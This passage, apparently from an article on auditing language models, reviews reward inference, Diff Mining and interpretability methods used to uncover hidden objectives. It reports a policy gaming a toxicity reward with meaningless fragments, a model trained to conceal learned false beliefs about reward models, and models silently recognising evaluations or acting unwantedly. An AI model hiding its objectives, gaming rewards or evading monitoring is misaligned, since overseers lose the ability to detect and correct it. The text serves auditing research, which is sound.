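This is the difference in implicit reward divided by β. A flexible enough score, fitted to unlimited answers, would therefore match the log-ratio up to a constant for each prompt. An auditor who has both models' weights can calculate the log-ratio directly. Bou and colleagues' method is more useful when only the answers are available, or when a simpler score makes the objective easier to examine.

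They tested the method on models that they had trained with a known reward. This reward came from a classifier of toxic text or, for helpfulness, from a separate reward model. The table shows how often the inferred reward scored the trained model's answer higher.

| Known goal | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| Helpfulness | 72.5% | 72.9% |

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because the two models sometimes write equally good answers. In the two-token example, even a perfect auditor could identify the best policy's answer only 67% of the time.

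Accuracy also does not show whether the inferred reward is safe to use. When Bou and colleagues divided the evidence into five rounds, the final reward for the 1-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than one inferred in a single round (75.2% versus 76.0%), although the estimate of its weights was much less uncertain. But a policy trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments, while policies trained on later rewards wrote normal text and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the original reward.

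An estimate can be narrow and still be wrong. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the evidence arrives in one round or five, so the narrowing must come from extra evidence or from the approximation. The method also assumes that a weighted sum of the chosen features can express the objective. If it can't, the estimate may narrow sharply around the wrong reward.

The uncertainty estimates did help find unfamiliar cases. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to identify the resulting answers. Uncertainty about the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88 on this task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and a toxicity classifier did little better than chance. This is a good reason to report the uncertainty along with the average.

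### Auditing the policy itself

Even with a perfect reward model, developers would need to audit the policy. Training may produce a policy that scores well for reasons the developers didn't intend, and the policy may behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. This is the strongest argument against the claim that a separate reward makes a system safe. Still, an explicit reward model gives auditors something independent to compare the policy with, which the implicit reward can't provide.

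Kocher and colleagues audit a policy with Diff Mining, which compares the policy's logits with those of its base model on ordinary web text. By default, they look at the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then count how often each token appears across the lists. At any one position, the logit difference equals the log-ratio plus a constant, so if a DPO model's base model is also its reference model, the listed tokens are the ones with the highest implicit rewards. Auditors can then use Diff Mining to search the model's implicit reward without knowing which prompts to try.

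Diff Mining was tested on a copy of a model from an auditing exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues. The model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, and further training had taught it to hide them. Some human teams had failed to uncover its objective after tens of hours. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, with "chocolate" ranked eighth. On Spanish or multilingual text, it found words for colours, which matched another claim.

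A list of words gives an auditor only a starting point. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 claims when they matched tokens to them, but an auditor who didn't would have to work out from "aluminum" and "calcium" that the model had learned the claim that reward models favor atomic numbers. The method also misses any behavior the base model already had, and it needs a base model with the same vocabulary.

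Other audits look inside the network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on near-term safety work. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may become a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. The team also uses interpretability methods to investigate why models have taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems.

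One such method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. During pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention this. On a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, automated auditors using this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without access to the training data. The method therefore suits policies whose preference comparisons are unavailable. But training rewards descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked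 their findings with independent methods.
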